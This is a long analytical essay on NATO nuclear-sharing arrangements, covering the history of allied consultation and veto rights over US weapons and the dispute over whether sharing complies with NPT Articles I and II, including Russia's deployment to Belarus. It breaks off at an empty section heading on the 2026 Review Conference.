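| Step | Who can say no | Can anyone compel a yes? |
|---|---|---|
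| Request | The commander or the attacked ally, by not asking | No, but the president can act without a request |
| NPG approval | Any member, on paper | No, but the United States can act outside NATO |
| Authorisation | The US president | No |
| Code and handover | The president, by withholding either | The president can order American personnel to comply |
| Order to fly | The host government | No, but the United States can send its own aircraft |
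| Take-off | The pilot, by disobeying | Only the host's own chain of command |

Only the president can rule out any use of the bomb by refusing. A refusal in the NPG could deprive the United States of help from allies such as Denmark and Poland, which support nuclear missions by refuelling aircraft, carrying out reconnaissance or attacking air defences. But the United States could do these jobs itself, as Majnemer notes, and some of those allies might help anyway.

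A few hosts obtained a written guarantee of a say in whether the weapons would be used. Italy and the United States agreed in 1962 to use the weapons stored in Italy only if both governments consented. Canada obtained a similar clause in 1963, with consultation "where practical", and West Germany obtained a weaker promise of consultation in 1968. The terms for other hosts are still secret.

These rights were much weaker in practice than on paper. Only the Jupiter missiles in Italy had a physical second key, and a Kennedy-era document described in the National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020) names host governments that Washington believed it did not need to consult.

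### What there would be time for

NATO practised the procedure in large exercises, and the results were not encouraging. During one in 1966, someone asked General Lyman Lemnitzer, then supreme commander, what he did with requests to use nuclear weapons. He said he put them on the secretary general's desk, and the secretary general dealt with them after that.

By 1975 the process was more structured. In that year's WINTEX exercise, requests to use nuclear weapons went to the Defence Planning Committee, where the allies dealt with defence after France left the military command. NATO's military advisers commented on each request, the committee discussed it, and the secretary general passed the committee's views to the nuclear powers. In London, a mock cabinet sent instructions to the British ambassador. American officials worried about how long the messages took to arrive. Commanders therefore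 sent a warning (a Whiskey message) before each request (a Romeo message) so that governments could start deliberating earlier.

Senior politicians rarely took part, so the exercises were a poor test of the hardest step, the political decision to use nuclear weapons. The West German ambassador complained in 1975 that his country had sent senior people but others had not. In Able Archer 83, military staff played the political leaders. Michaels also reports an observation from a 1968 exercise that staff officers worked on their requests until the situation looked desperate enough for leaders to agree. In a real war, ministers would have depended on the people asking for permission for much of their information.

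The allies accepted that the United States would not wait to consult them if the Soviet Union launched a surprise nuclear strike. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that presidents also authorized some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in an emergency, for instance against incoming bombers. Canada had negotiated a veto over the air-defence weapons on its soil, but in 1965 it accepted emergency rules under which the American general commanding North American air defence could fire them without asking Ottawa.

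Time may be less of a problem today. Lunn reported in 2018 that allied jets needed at least 30 days to become ready for a nuclear mission. If this is still roughly true, governments would have weeks to argue before their own aircraft could fly, although American aircraft might be ready sooner. But governments have had little practice at deciding on nuclear use. Steadfast Noon exercises the aircraft and their crews, which is easier, and NATO's political exercises after the Cold War stopped short of nuclear release because, officials told Lunn, including it would scare the public.

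### "Joint decision" with Britain

Britain was the first ally to seek a say in the use of American nuclear weapons. On 30 November 1950, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman told reporters that using nuclear weapons was under active consideration. American bombers were already using British bases, and Clement Attlee, the prime minister, flew to Washington within days. Truman promised Attlee that he would not use the bomb without consulting him unless the United States was under attack. He refused to put the promise in writing, saying that this would not make an unreliable man's word any better.

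The National Security Archive's *Consultation is Presidential Business* (2005) follows the British effort to make this promise firmer. In January 1952 Truman and Winston Churchill announced that the use of the British bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision", to be made "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time". Churchill could tell Parliament that the decision would be joint, but the qualification gave the Americans room to act without British agreement.

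The formula covered bases rather than weapons, so Britain had no say over a bomber that took off from Nebraska. Britain wanted to restore Truman's broader promise, but President Eisenhower refused in 1953. His advisers feared that other allies would hear of it and ask for the same. In *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation over Use of the Atomic Bomb*, Jones (2011) concludes from these exchanges that the Americans were determined to keep the decision to themselves.

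In 1958 two officials, Robert Murphy and Patrick Dean, worked out a procedure. If there was time, the president and prime minister would speak directly. If radar showed an incoming attack, commanders could send their bombers towards the Soviet Union, but the crews would turn back at a set line unless they received a definite order to continue. This let commanders get aircraft off runways that might soon be destroyed, while leaving the decision to attack to political leaders.

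Each new president or prime minister then renewed the understanding, usually at Britain's request. Britain also wanted freedom of action, so in 1961 it had the text amended to exclude British bombers carrying British weapons from the joint decision. In 1965 the two governments extended the understanding to American nuclear depth charges stored in Britain for Dutch aircraft, but kept the basic agreement secret from the Dutch.

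A State Department official wrote in 1958 that Britain feared both that the United States might not come to its defence in time and that it might drag Britain into a war. A British veto would have helped only with the second fear. The same was true for every other ally that asked for a share in the decision.

### The Athens guidelines

By May 1962 the United States had some 5,000 nuclear weapons in NATO Europe, and nobody was sure who could authorise their use. The head of the West German armed forces had said that NATO's supreme commander needed the unanimous approval of the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's highest political body. Others believed American commanders already had authority to fire if attacked. Dirk Stikker, NATO's secretary general, suggested weighted voting, or leaving the decision to a small group of states, but the United States would not accept either.

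At a meeting in Athens that month, ministers adopted guidelines that made consultation depend on the kind of attack:

- After a Soviet nuclear attack, the chances to consult would be "extremely limited".
- After a large conventional attack, the allies expected to consult.
- After a smaller or more ambiguous attack that conventional forces could not hold, the nuclear powers would consult the Council before deciding.

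The United States and Britain also promised to consult the Council about using nuclear weapons anywhere in the world, if time permitted. An ally's right to be consulted was therefore strongest in a limited war, where waiting was least dangerous. This was sensible, but it left the United States to judge which case applied and whether there was time. A 1985 US Senate report concluded that the guidelines did not make consultation mandatory.

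The ministers did not say how consultation would work. Two months later General Maxwell Taylor, a senior military adviser, told President Kennedy that nobody had officially defined the procedure for a Council decision. It was even unclear whether the supreme commander, General Lauris Norstad, could use the weapons once the president had released them. Norstad thought the Council would still have to decide, which could have meant fifteen ambassadors asking their capitals for instructions during an invasion.

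In 1968 the allies agreed to give "special weight" to the views of the countries most directly affected. These were the countries whose territory the weapons would be launched from or used on, those that supplied the warheads, and those that supplied the aircraft or missiles. This did not give them a veto, and nobody defined how much their views would count.

That summer NATO's staff sent governments a questionnaire asking, among other things, who would take the final decision. Every member except the United States answered. American officials argued that an enemy who knew the procedure could paralyse NATO by destroying one link in it, and Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, told Stikker's successor that detailed rules might tempt the Soviet Union to test the alliance. This argument has some merit, but the lack of detailed rules also left the president completely free to decide.

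### The Multilateral Force

The Multilateral Force (MLF) was the most ambitious attempt to give allies a share in the weapons themselves. Eisenhower and Norstad had imagined NATO as a nuclear power in its own right, and in 1960 officials considered putting 300 Polaris missiles under NATO Council control. US Secretary of State Dean Rusk offered sea-based missiles for a joint force at Athens.

Governments later negotiated over a version with 25 surface ships, each carrying eight Polaris missiles. The participating countries would own the ships and missiles jointly and share the cost. Every ship would have a crew of several nationalities so that no country could take a ship for itself. Surface ships allowed the Europeans a larger role, although submarines would have been much harder for the Soviet Union to find.

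The US Navy tested the mixed crews on a guided-missile destroyer, the USS *Claude V. Ricketts*. For about a year and a half from mid-1964, American sailors served on it alongside sailors from West Germany, Italy, Greece, Britain, the Netherlands and Turkey. The ship carried conventional weapons and no Polaris missiles. The trial tested whether sailors from seven navies could run a warship together, but it did not address who would give the order to fire.

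NATO governments never agreed on how to decide when to use a shared nuclear force. Giving every member a veto would probably make the force useless in a crisis, but majority voting could take the United States into a nuclear war it had voted against. In 1963 Klaus Knorr, an American strategist, proposed that all fifteen allies set policy by consensus in peacetime and that five of them decide by majority vote in war. Three countries without nuclear weapons could then outvote the United States and Britain, which Michaels thinks is scarcely credible. Norstad's scheme also used a majority vote, but would have let a dissenting nuclear power withhold any weapons it had not already committed to NATO.

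Washington wanted to keep its veto, which meant the ships could not fire without American consent. They would not help an ally that feared American hesitation, and would do little for one that feared American recklessness, because the United States could still attack with its own bombers and submarines. Albert Wohlstetter, another American strategist, had made both points about joint control in 1961.

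The strongest supporters of the Multilateral Force (MLF) were the West German government and officials in the US State Department, who hoped the force would satisfy West Germany without giving it a bomb of its own. Britain disliked the plan and in late 1964 proposed a different joint force built around existing national weapons. France was hostile, and Soviet objections complicated the talks on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. President Johnson stopped pressing the allies to accept the MLF in December 1964, and the plan lapsed over the next two years.

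Betts calls the MLF "pseudo-sharing" and thinks it lasted as long as it did because it let diplomats show they were taking the allies' worries seriously while they avoided settling the details. His explanation fits the record well, since the governments could not agree on the details that would have made the force real.

### The Nuclear Planning Group

In December 1966 NATO created the Nuclear Planning Group, largely at the urging of Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary. It offered the allies information and a role in planning, rather than the part-ownership of missiles they would have had under the MLF. France, which had just left NATO's integrated military command, stayed out.

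During the Cold War the defence ministers met in the NPG twice a year and the ambassadors met more often. They discussed the security of the weapons, their deployment, communications and arms control. A staff group prepares the work and still meets weekly. Its director is traditionally an American.

The group's main product was a set of rules for when NATO might use nuclear weapons first. The Provisional Political Guidelines of 1969 listed what ministers should consider before a first tactical use, and NATO revised them in 1986. The group also studied how NATO should tell an enemy that it was about to use a nuclear weapon, or had just done so. Warning the Soviet Union beforehand might persuade it to stop, but might also prompt it to strike first. The allies began this study in 1974 and still had no formal procedure in 1983.

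During the Cold War, the NPG was not meant to make decisions in wartime. The Defence Planning Committee, which NATO abolished in 2010, was responsible for those discussions. The 2022 factsheet makes the NPG's approval a condition of any nuclear mission, so it promises the allies more than they had before. Majnemer finds this puzzling because the United States resisted such a commitment for decades, arguing that it would weaken deterrence. The promise may constrain the United States relatively little, since it covers only NATO missions and the president can still order an American one.

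In 1977 the United States added a High Level Group of senior officials from national capitals. One official told Lunn that the aim was to involve "the people who write the instructions, not those who read them." The United States still chairs the group and largely decides how often it meets. The group's reports usually go straight to defence ministers.

The formal consultation process weakened after the Cold War. By 2018 NATO's ambassadors had apparently not met as the NPG for 15 years, and an official told Lunn that the allies had largely forgotten the old guidelines. Lunn also points out that the NPG does not depend on bombs in Europe, so consultations could continue even if the United States withdrew its bombs.

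### Britain declines a second key

In December 1979 NATO decided to station American cruise missiles in Europe to counter the Soviet Union's new SS-20s. Britain was to take 160, the first at Greenham Common in late 1983. The United States would own and operate them, and Britain would have no physical key. The Thor missiles of 1958 had needed both a British and an American key, so many people asked why the new missiles would not.

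A minister told Parliament that the British government had considered a dual key and rejected it in 1979 (Hansard, 1983). Many critics of that decision supported the missiles. About 35 Conservative MPs signed a motion calling for a second key. David Owen, a former foreign secretary, argued that most of the public would accept the missiles if Britain had a second key.

Michael Heseltine, the defence secretary, argued against a dual key mainly on cost. He told MPs, in exchanges published in Hansard's *Cruise Missiles* (1983), that it would mean owning and operating the missiles, which would cost about £1 billion over ten years. A month earlier, he had said it could also take more than 1,000 British service personnel. The Thor precedent supported him, because the RAF had owned and run those missiles. But it is hard to see why Britain could not have fitted its own lock without buying the missiles,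 and the debate never really settled this.

Margaret Thatcher and four senior ministers discussed whether to request a second key on 8 March. According to the minutes, the UK Cabinet's *Nuclear Defence Policy* (1983), they feared that a request would suggest that Britain now wanted to restrain the United States rather than make sure it would defend Europe. It might also damage American cooperation on Trident, the submarine missile Britain was buying. Italy would demand a key too. West Germany could not have one for domestic political reasons, and it had agreed to take missiles only if another European country did so on similar terms, so the whole NATO plan might then collapse. The minutes do not list money among the ministers' reasons.

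The ministers also thought a missile with two keys would deter the Soviet Union less than one with a single key. Denzil Davies, a Labour MP, had used much the same reasoning against the government a week earlier. He asked whether a British veto would defeat the purpose of the missiles, since Europe had wanted weapons that the Soviet Union would see as wholly American.

The British government looked for substitutes for dual-key control. Heseltine proposed adding 200 British troops to the 220 already promised for guarding the missiles, so that Britain would provide up to two-thirds of the total force. Ministers also discussed sending the prime minister's consent to the base through British channels. An order to fire would not have been valid until that consent arrived, so the arrangement would in effect have been a second key.

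The hardest point in the talks with Washington was whether the missiles could leave their base without British agreement. Crews were meant to drive them to firing sites in the countryside. Britain treated this as a step towards use, while the Americans treated it as a way to protect the missiles from attack and left the decision to military commanders. The updated agreement of May 1983 referred the matter to NATO's procedures, without the separate guarantee Britain had sought. In practice the convoys still needed British help to move, which the US Senate report of 1985 described as an "effective potential veto".

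Thatcher told the Commons on 12 May 1983 that nobody would launch a nuclear weapon from British territory without the prime minister's agreement (Hansard, 1983). In a letter that December, she wrote that President Reagan had described the arrangements as "tantamount to a veto" (Thatcher, 1983).

In private, the ministers thought no president would break the promise, partly because he had plenty of other weapons he could use without British consent. They were probably right, but on this reasoning a president would respect the British veto because he could do without the missiles it covered.

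### Influence or its appearance

Historians and strategists still disagree about whether consultation gave the allies any real influence. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence journal, argues from newly declassified files that it did. Its best example is the 1969 guidelines. Allies without nuclear weapons helped write the doctrine for first use, which reassured them. Kamp (2025), in *Basics of a New Nuclear Strategy for NATO*, likewise stresses that after years of discussion the allies agreed on guidelines, consultation rules and common ideas about targets.

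Italy's case is further evidence that persistent allies could change the American position. Italy asked for a joint decision on all the nuclear weapons on its soil. American officials instead offered vague language about NATO procedures, but Italy held out and the United States conceded.

The argument that consultation gave allies little say over nuclear use rests mostly on what American officials wrote to each other. In 1969 they discussed letting NATO's supreme commander consult Washington informally, without telling the other allies that he was considering nuclear weapons. They also saw no duty to consult NATO about a formal request until the United States had tentatively decided to grant it. In 1974 Donald Rumsfeld, then the American ambassador to NATO, told the allies that consultation did not aim to produce a collective view.

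The year before, the United States and the Soviet Union had signed an agreement to consult each other urgently if nuclear war threatened. Washington had shown the text to Britain but had not consulted all the other allies. Some allies concluded that Washington was promising its enemy more consultation than it promised them. American officials replied that the agreement left their obligations to NATO unchanged.

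Much of the disagreement about allied influence comes from looking at different decisions. The allies had some influence over plans made in peacetime, which matters because leaders in a fast-moving war would probably choose among options that planners had already prepared. The allies could expect at most to be heard on the decision to use a weapon. Betts calls nuclear sharing since the 1960s symbolic but thinks the symbol has political value.

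Some allies did not want more control. West German officials recognised that a delay in deciding on nuclear use could mean fighting, and perhaps nuclear explosions, deeper inside their own country, so leaving the decision to Washington had advantages. In the 1950s, some in the Danish government worried that if voters knew Denmark could influence a decision on nuclear use, they would press the government to say no.

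Several newer NATO members want a more credible nuclear force but have less experience with the subject. One official told Lunn that they tended to attend as "concerned spectators", looking for information and reassurance.

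## How sharing was justified under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature on 1 July 1968, thousands of American nuclear weapons were in allied countries, and allied crews were training to use many of them. The United States signed the treaty and kept these arrangements. It argued that the treaty covers warheads but not the aircraft that carry them, that allies may plan together, that a bomb under American guard has not been transferred, and that the treaty would no longer apply once a war had begun. The claim about war is by far the weakest, and much of the rest of the argument depends on it.

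### The words of the treaty

The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia (as the Soviet Union's successor), Britain, France and China. Every other member has promised not to become one.

In Article I, each nuclear-weapon state promises "not to transfer to any recipient whatsoever nuclear weapons" or other nuclear explosives, or "control over such weapons or explosive devices directly, or indirectly". It also promises not to "assist, encourage, or induce" any non-nuclear-weapon state to make nuclear weapons, acquire them or gain control over them. In Article II, each non-nuclear-weapon state promises "not to receive the transfer from any transferor whatsoever" of such weapons or control over them, and not to make or acquire them.

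The drafters defined neither "transfer" nor "control". They also wrote nothing about aircraft, missiles, pilot training, joint planning or storage on an ally's territory.

*Comments on the Proposed Revision of the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Johnson, 1966), a State Department memorandum of July 1966, records a discussion of possible treaty language. Adrian Fisher, deputy director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, considered the Atomic Energy Act's existing ban on the "transfer" of weapons to other countries a good model because it was compatible with the existing agreements with allies. Allied pilots had indeed sat on alert with American bombs under their aircraft while that ban was in force.

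### The American answers of April 1967

NATO governments wanted to know what they could still do under the new treaty, and West Germany was the most anxious. In January 1967 William Foster, who headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, went to Bonn and answered twelve German questions. American officials wrote an early version of the answers into an oral note that February, the US Department of State's *Interpretations Regarding Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty Formulations* (1967). They then cut the list to four questions. Alberque (2017), in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO’s Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*, an archival study, prints the final text of 28 April 1967 in full. The Americans gave these answers:

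- **Delivery vehicles.** The treaty covers "bombs and warheads", so the United States may supply allies with aircraft and missiles to carry them.
- **Consultation.** Allies may consult and plan on nuclear defence as long as no weapons, and no control over weapons, pass to them as a result.
- **Deployment.** Keeping American-owned and American-controlled weapons on allied territory involves no transfer "unless and until a decision were made to go to war". At that point the treaty "would no longer be controlling".
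- **European unity.** A future federal European state could inherit the nuclear status of a member such as France or Britain.

All four answers follow from the principle that the treaty "deals only with what is prohibited, not with what is permitted". This is a fairly ordinary way to read a treaty, since governments are generally free to do what they haven't promised not to do. But it doesn't settle how broadly to read the prohibition.

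President Johnson sent the treaty to the Senate on 9 July 1968, and the questions and answers went into the congressional record that day. Secretary of State Dean Rusk supplied the covering letter. These papers show what the US government believed it had signed, but they are not part of the treaty, and no other government signed them.

### The bargain in New York

The treaty's wording was a compromise between the United States and the Soviet Union. In August 1965 the United States proposed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons into the "national control" of a state without them, which would have allowed the jointly owned fleet of the Multilateral Force. The Soviet Union replied in September with a draft that would have denied such states any right "to participate in the ownership, control or use of nuclear weapons".

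Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff thought the Soviet draft would outlaw NATO's existing arrangements as well as the proposed fleet. He guessed that Moscow might drop the wording that threatened those arrangements if Washington gave up the fleet, which is roughly what happened about a year later.

Soviet officials worried mainly about West Germany. Alberque found that Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, raised no objection to existing NATO practice in 1963 and told Foster in June 1966 that this practice did not concern Moscow. Dobrynin feared that a joint force would start with an American veto and end with majority voting.

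Rusk and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, met in New York on 22 September 1966 and agreed to draft Articles I and II together. The next day the Soviet delegation publicly accused the West of leaving loopholes for West Germany, and Rusk complained sharply when he saw Gromyko again on the 24th. Gromyko then accepted that the treaty should list only what it banned, and that it should cover warheads but not delivery systems.

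A small working group argued for several days over individual words, especially "transfer." The Soviet negotiators gave up several terms that would have prohibited NATO's sharing practice.

| What the Soviet side had wanted to ban | NATO practice it threatened |
|---|---|
| "Participation in" nuclear arrangements | Joint planning and consultation |
| "Access" to nuclear weapons | Allied crews handling the weapons |
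| Information on how to use them | Training of allied crews |
| "Emplacement" on allied territory | Storage at bases in host countries |

In return, the United States accepted a text that ruled out the Multilateral Force and banned passing weapons to a group of states. President Johnson had reportedly thought there was "not one chance in a hundred" that the Soviet Union would accept the deal.

### Agreement or silence

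Governments and historians still disagree about how much of NATO's nuclear sharing the Soviet Union accepted. Alberque had worked on arms control for the US government and was a NATO official when he published his study in a personal capacity. He concludes that the United States and the Soviet Union wrote the treaty together to make it compatible with NATO's arrangements.

*Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*, a study by Degtyarev and Semenov from the PIR Center, a Russian research institute, finds only a tacit understanding that a public challenge would wreck the deal. It relies considerably on the recollections of Roland Timerbaev, one of the Soviet negotiators. In his account, the two sides never formally settled what "control" meant, and the Americans told Moscow their interpretation without asking it to agree in public. Fisher told Congress that one reason for not asking was that the Soviet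 Union could hardly endorse "certain arrangements that we keep secret".

The two studies conflict most directly over what happened after Foster gave the questions and answers to Alexei Roshchin, his Soviet counterpart, on 28 April 1967. Alberque writes that the Soviets took the document without comment and never mentioned it, or NATO, in later speeches to the Geneva disarmament committee that negotiated the treaty. Degtyarev and Semenov write that Roshchin said on 27 May that his government was not bound by "unilateral interpretations". Both accounts could be right if Roshchin said this privately, since Alberque's evidence here is mostly the public record.

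American documents support the Russian study on one narrow point, that the Soviets did not explicitly agree to NATO's arrangements. A March 1967 briefing paper for American officials, published by the National Security Archive, said the Soviets understood the US interpretations but would not publicly approve the arrangements. In April 1968 Nicholas Katzenbach, the under secretary of state, wrote that Articles I and II did not explicitly permit the arrangements because Moscow had refused to endorse them. He added that the United States had warned the Soviets of "a very serious problem" if they officially opposed its reading.

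Washington sought only "Soviet silence, or non-contradiction" rather than explicit agreement, in a phrase quoted by Alberque. Rusk thought that if the two powers publicly contradicted each other on a crucial point, it would be "hard to see how we could pretend there was a treaty".

The official American claim that the Soviet Union agreed is therefore too strong if it means explicit consent. But Soviet conduct still weakens Russia's later complaints. Soviet negotiators knew how the United States interpreted the treaty and dropped the wording that would have ruled out that interpretation, and the Soviet Union never publicly challenged it. International lawyers call this acquiescence, which can bind a state that stays silent when it ought to object. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (Hood, 2025), a legal study, leaves open whether acquiescence bound the Soviet Union, partly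 because Katzenbach doubted that the American interpretation was binding on Moscow.

The Soviet Union had its own reasons to keep quiet about nuclear sharing, since it had built at least a dozen nuclear storage sites in Poland, Czechoslovakia and East Germany and passed them off as communications centres. Degtyarev and Semenov stress that the Soviet Union shared far less than the United States did. Host countries could not enter the sites, and Bulgarian units that trained to transport warheads did not know how big the warheads were.

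Soviet forces may still have planned to hand warheads over to allies in a war. The two Russian researchers say they cannot exclude it, and Pacific Forum (2025) cites a Polish historian's work on the Vistula programme, which concerned nuclear weapons for the Polish army in wartime. A treaty that banned storage on allied soil would also have restricted the Soviet Union.

### Storage and training

Two governments cannot settle a treaty's meaning for 191 members, whatever Moscow accepted. Hood therefore goes back to the general rules for interpreting treaties, which start with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Lawyers also consider what the members have since agreed or consistently done, and they look at the negotiating records if real doubt remains.

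She finds that the ordinary meaning of "transfer" supports both sides. One dictionary sense is to move something from one place to another, which covers flying a bomb from the United States to Volkel. Another is to hand over possession or control, and the Dutch have neither while American airmen guard the vault. The treaty's purpose does not settle the matter either, because the two sides disagree about what counts as proliferation.

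The United States has the better argument on whether the treaty lets it store weapons in allied countries. Article I bans transfers "to any recipient", and a bomb that stays in American custody has no obvious recipient. The negotiating record also supports this reading. Soviet proposals had allowed weapons on allied territory under the owner's command. India wanted a much stricter treaty and complained that the final text did not address storage abroad or the training of foreign troops. In 1968 Mauritius also listed storage among the treaty's weaknesses. Both governments wanted a ban and thought the treaty lacked one, so their complaints are fairly good evidence that it permits storage.

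However, Czechoslovakia's delegate praised the same text for leaving "no loop-holes", and Poland had argued earlier that even a purely physical transfer should be illegal.

The American argument also requires the United States to have actual custody of the weapons, so the claim that no transfer takes place was much harder to defend under the alert arrangements of 1960 than it is today.

Training is harder to justify. A Belgian pilot who practises delivering a B61 is learning to use a weapon his country has promised never to receive. Article I also forbids the United States to "assist" a state in acquiring control of a nuclear weapon. Russia centred its 2015 complaint to the treaty's members on the charge that NATO states were training servicemen to use nuclear weapons.

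Foster told the West Germans in January 1967 that allies could own, handle and train on delivery vehicles as long as these carried no real warheads. This reasonably answers the charge that training is itself a transfer, since a practice bomb is not a nuclear weapon. It does little to answer the charge that training prepares for a transfer, because the exercise has little military point unless the United States might someday hand over the real bomb. Practising for the handover is lawful if the handover itself would be, but if the handover would breach the treaty, the pilots are training every year to commit that breach.

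### Planning as a form of control

Critics also object to the allies' role in the Nuclear Planning Group. Hood notes that "control" can mean complete power over something or only a restraining influence on it. If any member of the group can block a nuclear mission, as NATO's 2022 factsheet implies, then a member such as Denmark has some restraining influence over American bombs.

This argument is unlikely to persuade many governments that don't already object to NATO. During the negotiations, Britain's delegate defined proliferation as gaining the ability to fire nuclear weapons without a nuclear state's agreement, and a right to be heard in Brussels doesn't give a government that ability. President Johnson had given the Soviet leader Alexei Kosygin much the same definition in January 1966.

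But the argument is awkward for NATO, which tells its members that they share in nuclear decisions while assuring the rest of the world that the United States alone controls the weapons. The legal case is stronger when the allies have less actual say in those decisions.

### If war begins

American officials wrote that deployment involved no transfer "unless and until" a decision to go to war. This implies that there would be a transfer after such a decision, which is why the United States needed the wartime clause.

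Fisher explained in 1966, in a passage that Degtyarev and Semenov quote, that the treaty was meant to help prevent nuclear war. Once general hostilities had broken out, he reasoned, it could no longer serve that purpose, and a nuclear power would be free to give weapons to an ally. According to Alberque, Rusk and Gromyko had similarly agreed in New York that the treaty would not deal with control of nuclear weapons in a general war, when "all bets are off".

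Nothing in the treaty's text supports the idea that it lapses automatically when fighting starts. Article X lets a member withdraw if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk, but it must explain those events and give three months' notice. That procedure would be rather odd in a treaty meant to lapse automatically in war. In 2011 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted draft articles under which armed conflict does not automatically end or suspend a treaty. The articles are not binding, but they are quite influential.

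Hood also relies on the treaty's 1985 review conference, where Peru complained about plans to hand over control in a war and the members agreed by consensus on the aim of preventing further proliferation "under any circumstances". She treats the phrase as an agreement that Articles I and II apply in wartime, which perhaps reads too much into it. The phrase appears in a sentence about shared objectives, and NATO governments joined the consensus without giving up their plans. Her argument from the treaty's text is strong even without this phrase, and she considers the wartime question the only part of the dispute that the rules of interpretation settle.

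It is also unclear which wars the clause covers. Fisher spoke of "general hostilities", and Rusk and Gromyko spoke of general war. The 1967 answer mentions only a decision "to go to war", which is a lower threshold. The United States could, for example, release a single bomb to a Belgian F-16 to stop a limited Russian advance in the Baltic states and keep the fighting from becoming a general war. If the clause covers only general war, the treaty would still apply when the Belgians received the bomb.

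Withdrawing first would probably take too long, because allied jets might be ready for a nuclear mission well before the three months' notice ran out.

The alliance could drop the wartime clause and argue that control isn't transferred even in war, because the president authorises the strike, the United States supplies the code and an American general directs the operation. Degtyarev and Semenov reply that once the code has arrived, the aircraft carries only a foreign pilot and a nuclear bomb. They have a point, because no American could physically stop the pilot during the flight.

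Russia and China go further and say that releasing the bombs would create several new nuclear-armed states. Van Hooft (2026), in *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes*, calls their concerns self-serving. He points out that the allies have no operational control in peacetime, and that needing permission from both the American president and European leaders makes use less likely. His argument is a good answer to the worry that sharing makes nuclear war more likely, but it leaves the wartime handover unexplained. Still, "new nuclear-armed states" seems an exaggeration for countries that would receive specific bombs for specific missions and could not replace them.

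The clause matters in peacetime because NATO members train, certify aircraft and hold annual exercises on the assumption that the handover would be legal. No court is likely to rule on whether it is legal during a nuclear war.

### What other governments knew when they signed

The United States published its interpretation eight days after the treaty opened for signature, when 56 states had already signed. Hood cites American records showing that officials deliberately waited.

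NATO governments had seen the answers in 1967, and some other governments friendly to the United States also knew of them. *Cablegram from Bailey to Department of External Affairs* (Bailey, 1968), sent by an Australian diplomat in Ottawa in April 1968, relayed a Canadian legal opinion that cited the American interpretation of Articles I and II. An earlier history of the treaty says the Americans also told "key delegations" in Geneva.

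Sweden sat on the Geneva committee but apparently signed the treaty without knowing the American position. A Swedish diplomat said so in 1999, and added that allied use of nuclear weapons in war went against his country's reasons for joining. Hood found no sign in the committee's records that its members ever discussed the interpretation together. This matters legally because negotiating records count as evidence of a treaty's meaning only if they show an understanding that all the negotiators shared.

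But the practice itself was publicly known. In November 1965 the New York Times ran an article headlined "We Are Already Sharing the Bomb", and delegates had discussed NATO's stockpile at the United Nations. After the Senate papers appeared, a state that disliked the American reading still had time to object publicly or delay ratification, since the treaty did not enter into force until March 1970.

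Any foreign ministry could have read about the bombs stored in West Germany, so the complaint about secrecy is weak in their case. It is much stronger for the wartime clause, which nobody could have worked out from the treaty's text.

### Objections since 1970

The treaty's members review it about every five years, and nuclear sharing comes up regularly but takes little of their time. The first review, in 1975, gave the United States its most useful precedent because the final document stated that all parties had "faithfully observed" Articles I and II, at a time when both superpowers openly kept weapons in allied countries. Yugoslavia recorded its disagreement with the document.

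Washington faced more objections at later conferences. Morocco raised doubts about foreign deployments in 1980, and Sri Lanka said in 1985 that moving weapons to an ally's territory was already a forbidden transfer. In 1995 the Philippines challenged the Netherlands to say whether it was a nuclear or a non-nuclear state.

The broadest opposition comes from the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 countries outside the main military alliances. In 2022 it called nuclear sharing "a clear violation" of Articles I and II. Its members have long objected to unequal treatment as well as to the weapons. India, which never joined the treaty, argued during the negotiations that there could not be "three categories of nations", including a special one for the allies of nuclear powers. China told the 2022 conference that sharing "is itself nuclear proliferation", but did not allege a breach of particular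 articles.

The number of states on each side does not settle the legal question. Later practice can establish a treaty's meaning only where it shows that the parties agree, and they have never agreed on storage, training and planning.

Hood suggests that opponents instead use Article VI, which obliges every member to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. She argues that NATO states making honest progress would by now have begun to give up sharing. This argument avoids the dispute over "transfer", but NATO can point to the steep fall in the American arsenal in Europe since 1971. It also applies equally to missiles in North Dakota, so it gives little reason to object to sharing in particular. It is more effective against extending sharing to new host countries, which is hard to present as a step towards disarmament.

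### Russia's reversal and Belarus

Russia first accused NATO of breaking the treaty in 2014. Degtyarev and Semenov offer several reasons for the change. Russia had moved its short-range nuclear weapons back to storage on its territory in the 1990s, while the United States kept bombs in Europe and was making them more accurate. Washington also wanted to bring Russia's short-range weapons into arms control talks, and Russia could usefully respond by demanding that the American bombs leave first. The United States had also just accused Russia of breaking two other agreements, including the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

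These reasons explain why the old understanding no longer suited Moscow, but they don't show that Articles I and II had changed meaning or that Soviet diplomats had misread them in 1966.

At the 2022 review conference, Russia repeated its claim that NATO's practice was contrary to Articles I and II. On 25 March 2023, President Vladimir Putin announced that he would place nuclear weapons in Belarus. In February 2022, Belarusian voters had approved a new constitution that dropped a ban on such weapons. Russian instructors started training Belarusian personnel in April 2023, and Putin said in June that the first warheads had arrived. Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, declared the deliveries complete that December, though outside researchers have not confirmed this.

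Putin justified the move by saying that the United States had for decades placed weapons with its allies and trained their pilots. "We agreed that we will do the same," he said, insisting that Russia was not violating its obligations. He needed hardly any legal argument of his own because he could use the American one: the weapons stay under Russian control, the treaty doesn't mention delivery vehicles, and training is not a transfer.

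Russia cannot easily argue that NATO's arrangements break Articles I and II while maintaining that its own deployment in Belarus is legal. If NATO's arrangements break those articles, then storing warheads in Belarus and training Belarusian crews very probably do too.

The precedent also limits the legal objections that the United States and its allies can make. They can call the Belarus deployment dangerous or provocative, but if they called it a breach of Articles I and II, they would have to explain why the deployment at Büchel is different. NATO's practice is older than the treaty, and the negotiators knew about it, but Articles I and II contain no exception for older arrangements. The American answers of 1967 depend on a definition of "transfer" that Russia can also use.

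### The 2026 Review Conference

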